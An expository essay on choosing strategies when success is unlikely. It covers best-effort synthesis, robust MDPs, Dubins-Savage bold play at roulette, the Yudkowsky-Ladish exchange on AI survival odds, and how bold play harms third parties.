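An agent should choose its assumptions about its environment carefully. In an example from *Best-Effort Synthesis*, the droid C-3PO from *Star Wars* has to load boxes onto a ship. His captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if boxes remain when the ship has to leave. Luke Skywalker may or may not come to rescue him. C-3PO can't guarantee his survival, but his best effort is to keep loading.

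A programmer might instead give him the goal "either I survive or the captors break their own rules". A strategy that loads nothing on the first step can then be undominated. For example, some captors might break their rules by sparing him if he loads nothing, but send the ship off before he can finish if he starts work, and then dismantle him as their rules require. Loading nothing is the only way to meet the goal against these captors, even though it gets him dismantled by captors who always follow their rules. The assumptions should therefore limit which environments the agent considers, and not give it another way to meet its goal.

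To compute a best-effort strategy, the algorithm solves several games on the same map of possible situations. In one, the environment opposes the agent, and in another, it cooperates. The agent follows the strategy from the first game wherever that guarantees success, and the cooperative one everywhere else. For goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request is eventually granted", the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Computing time can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the goal and the assumptions, and this is already over four billion at n = 5. Deciding whether a guaranteed strategy exists is in the same complexity class, so by this measure computing a best-effort strategy is no harder.

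The same idea can break ties between policies that are equally good in the worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, only one of which provides a reward. From the other state, one action reaches the rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and a second action reaches it with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is zero and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so an agent that considers only the worst case is indifferent between them. The second action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing it is worth about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the first. Abate and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is both undominated and optimal in the worst case, and they can compute one with little extra work.

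Dominance alone is a weak guide, though. If the left exit is open in 99% of such caves and the right exit in 1%, flying right is still best-effort. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) also warns that undominated strategies can be too optimistic. For example, a route with a penalty of 1 if every other driver gives way and 100 otherwise is not dominated by a route with a constant penalty of 5. A pilot or driver with even rough probabilities should use them.

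### Why near-certain ruin favours risk

Suppose somebody has 50 units of money, needs 100, and can get the rest only by betting on red at roulette. On a wheel with two zeros, each bet wins with probability 18/38, or about 47.4%. Making small bets leads to almost certain ruin, even though it feels safer.

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains the mathematics, which comes from a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. If r is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, a gambler who starts with x equal stakes and needs a of them succeeds with probability

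(rˣ − 1)/(rᵃ − 1)

Here r is 20/18. The table gives the results for different stakes.

| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.4% | 1 |
| 25 | 44.8% | 4 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 24 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 92 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 940 |

On average, the casino keeps about 5.3% of every stake. The gambler who bets everything at once stakes only 50 units, while the one who bets single units stakes about 940 in total. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy beats bold play, in which the gambler always stakes everything or just enough to reach the target. But Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth show in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (1972) that under some limits on stakes, betting as much as the rules allow is not always optimal.

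The advice reverses if the odds are favourable. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* reports that Sheldon Ross proved the gambler should then bet one unit at a time. A slightly pessimistic estimate of the odds can greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose the gambler believes the chance of winning each bet is 47.4%, but it is really 52.6%. Betting everything at once succeeds 52.6% of the time, while unit bets would have succeeded 99.5% of the time.

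People who expect disaster may also make the opposite mistake and trust an unlikely rescue plan because they think nothing else can save them. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against doing this with AI. He thought AI would very likely kill everyone, and proposed that people try to raise the log-odds of survival, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the chance of survival. On this scale, going from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as much as going from 1% to about 2%, so work can seem worthwhile even when success remains very unlikely. He warned against basing plans on a convenient assumption just because everyone is doomed if it is false. People who reason this way tend to add further assumptions, and three independent assumptions that are each 20% likely are all true only 0.8% of the time. Their plans also take resources from work that might help if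 events went unexpectedly well.

In a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts the aim but finds Yudkowsky's slogan of dying with dignity demotivating. He prefers a rule from card games that a losing player should plan around the few cards that could still win. He concedes that this may tempt people to rely on improbable but comforting assumptions, but thinks it reasonable to work on something that any successful plan would need. Neither of them discusses a drawback of the log-odds scale, which counts every doubling of the odds as the same gain. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of survival by about 17 percentage points, but a 0.1% chance by only 0.1. Someone who cares only about surviving and is unsure which of these situations they are in should therefore give much more weight to work that helps in the more hopeful one.

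Bold play becomes harmful when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a company has 90 units and owes 100. If it closes now, its creditors receive 90 and its owners nothing. If the owners instead stake everything on a project with a 10% chance of returning 150 and a 90% chance of returning nothing, they gain 5 on average and the creditors lose 80. Similarly, a driver about to hit a wall may have a small chance of escaping by swerving into oncoming traffic. If the driver counts only their own survival, almost any chance seems worth taking, even though swerving endangers people in other cars who were not going to crash.
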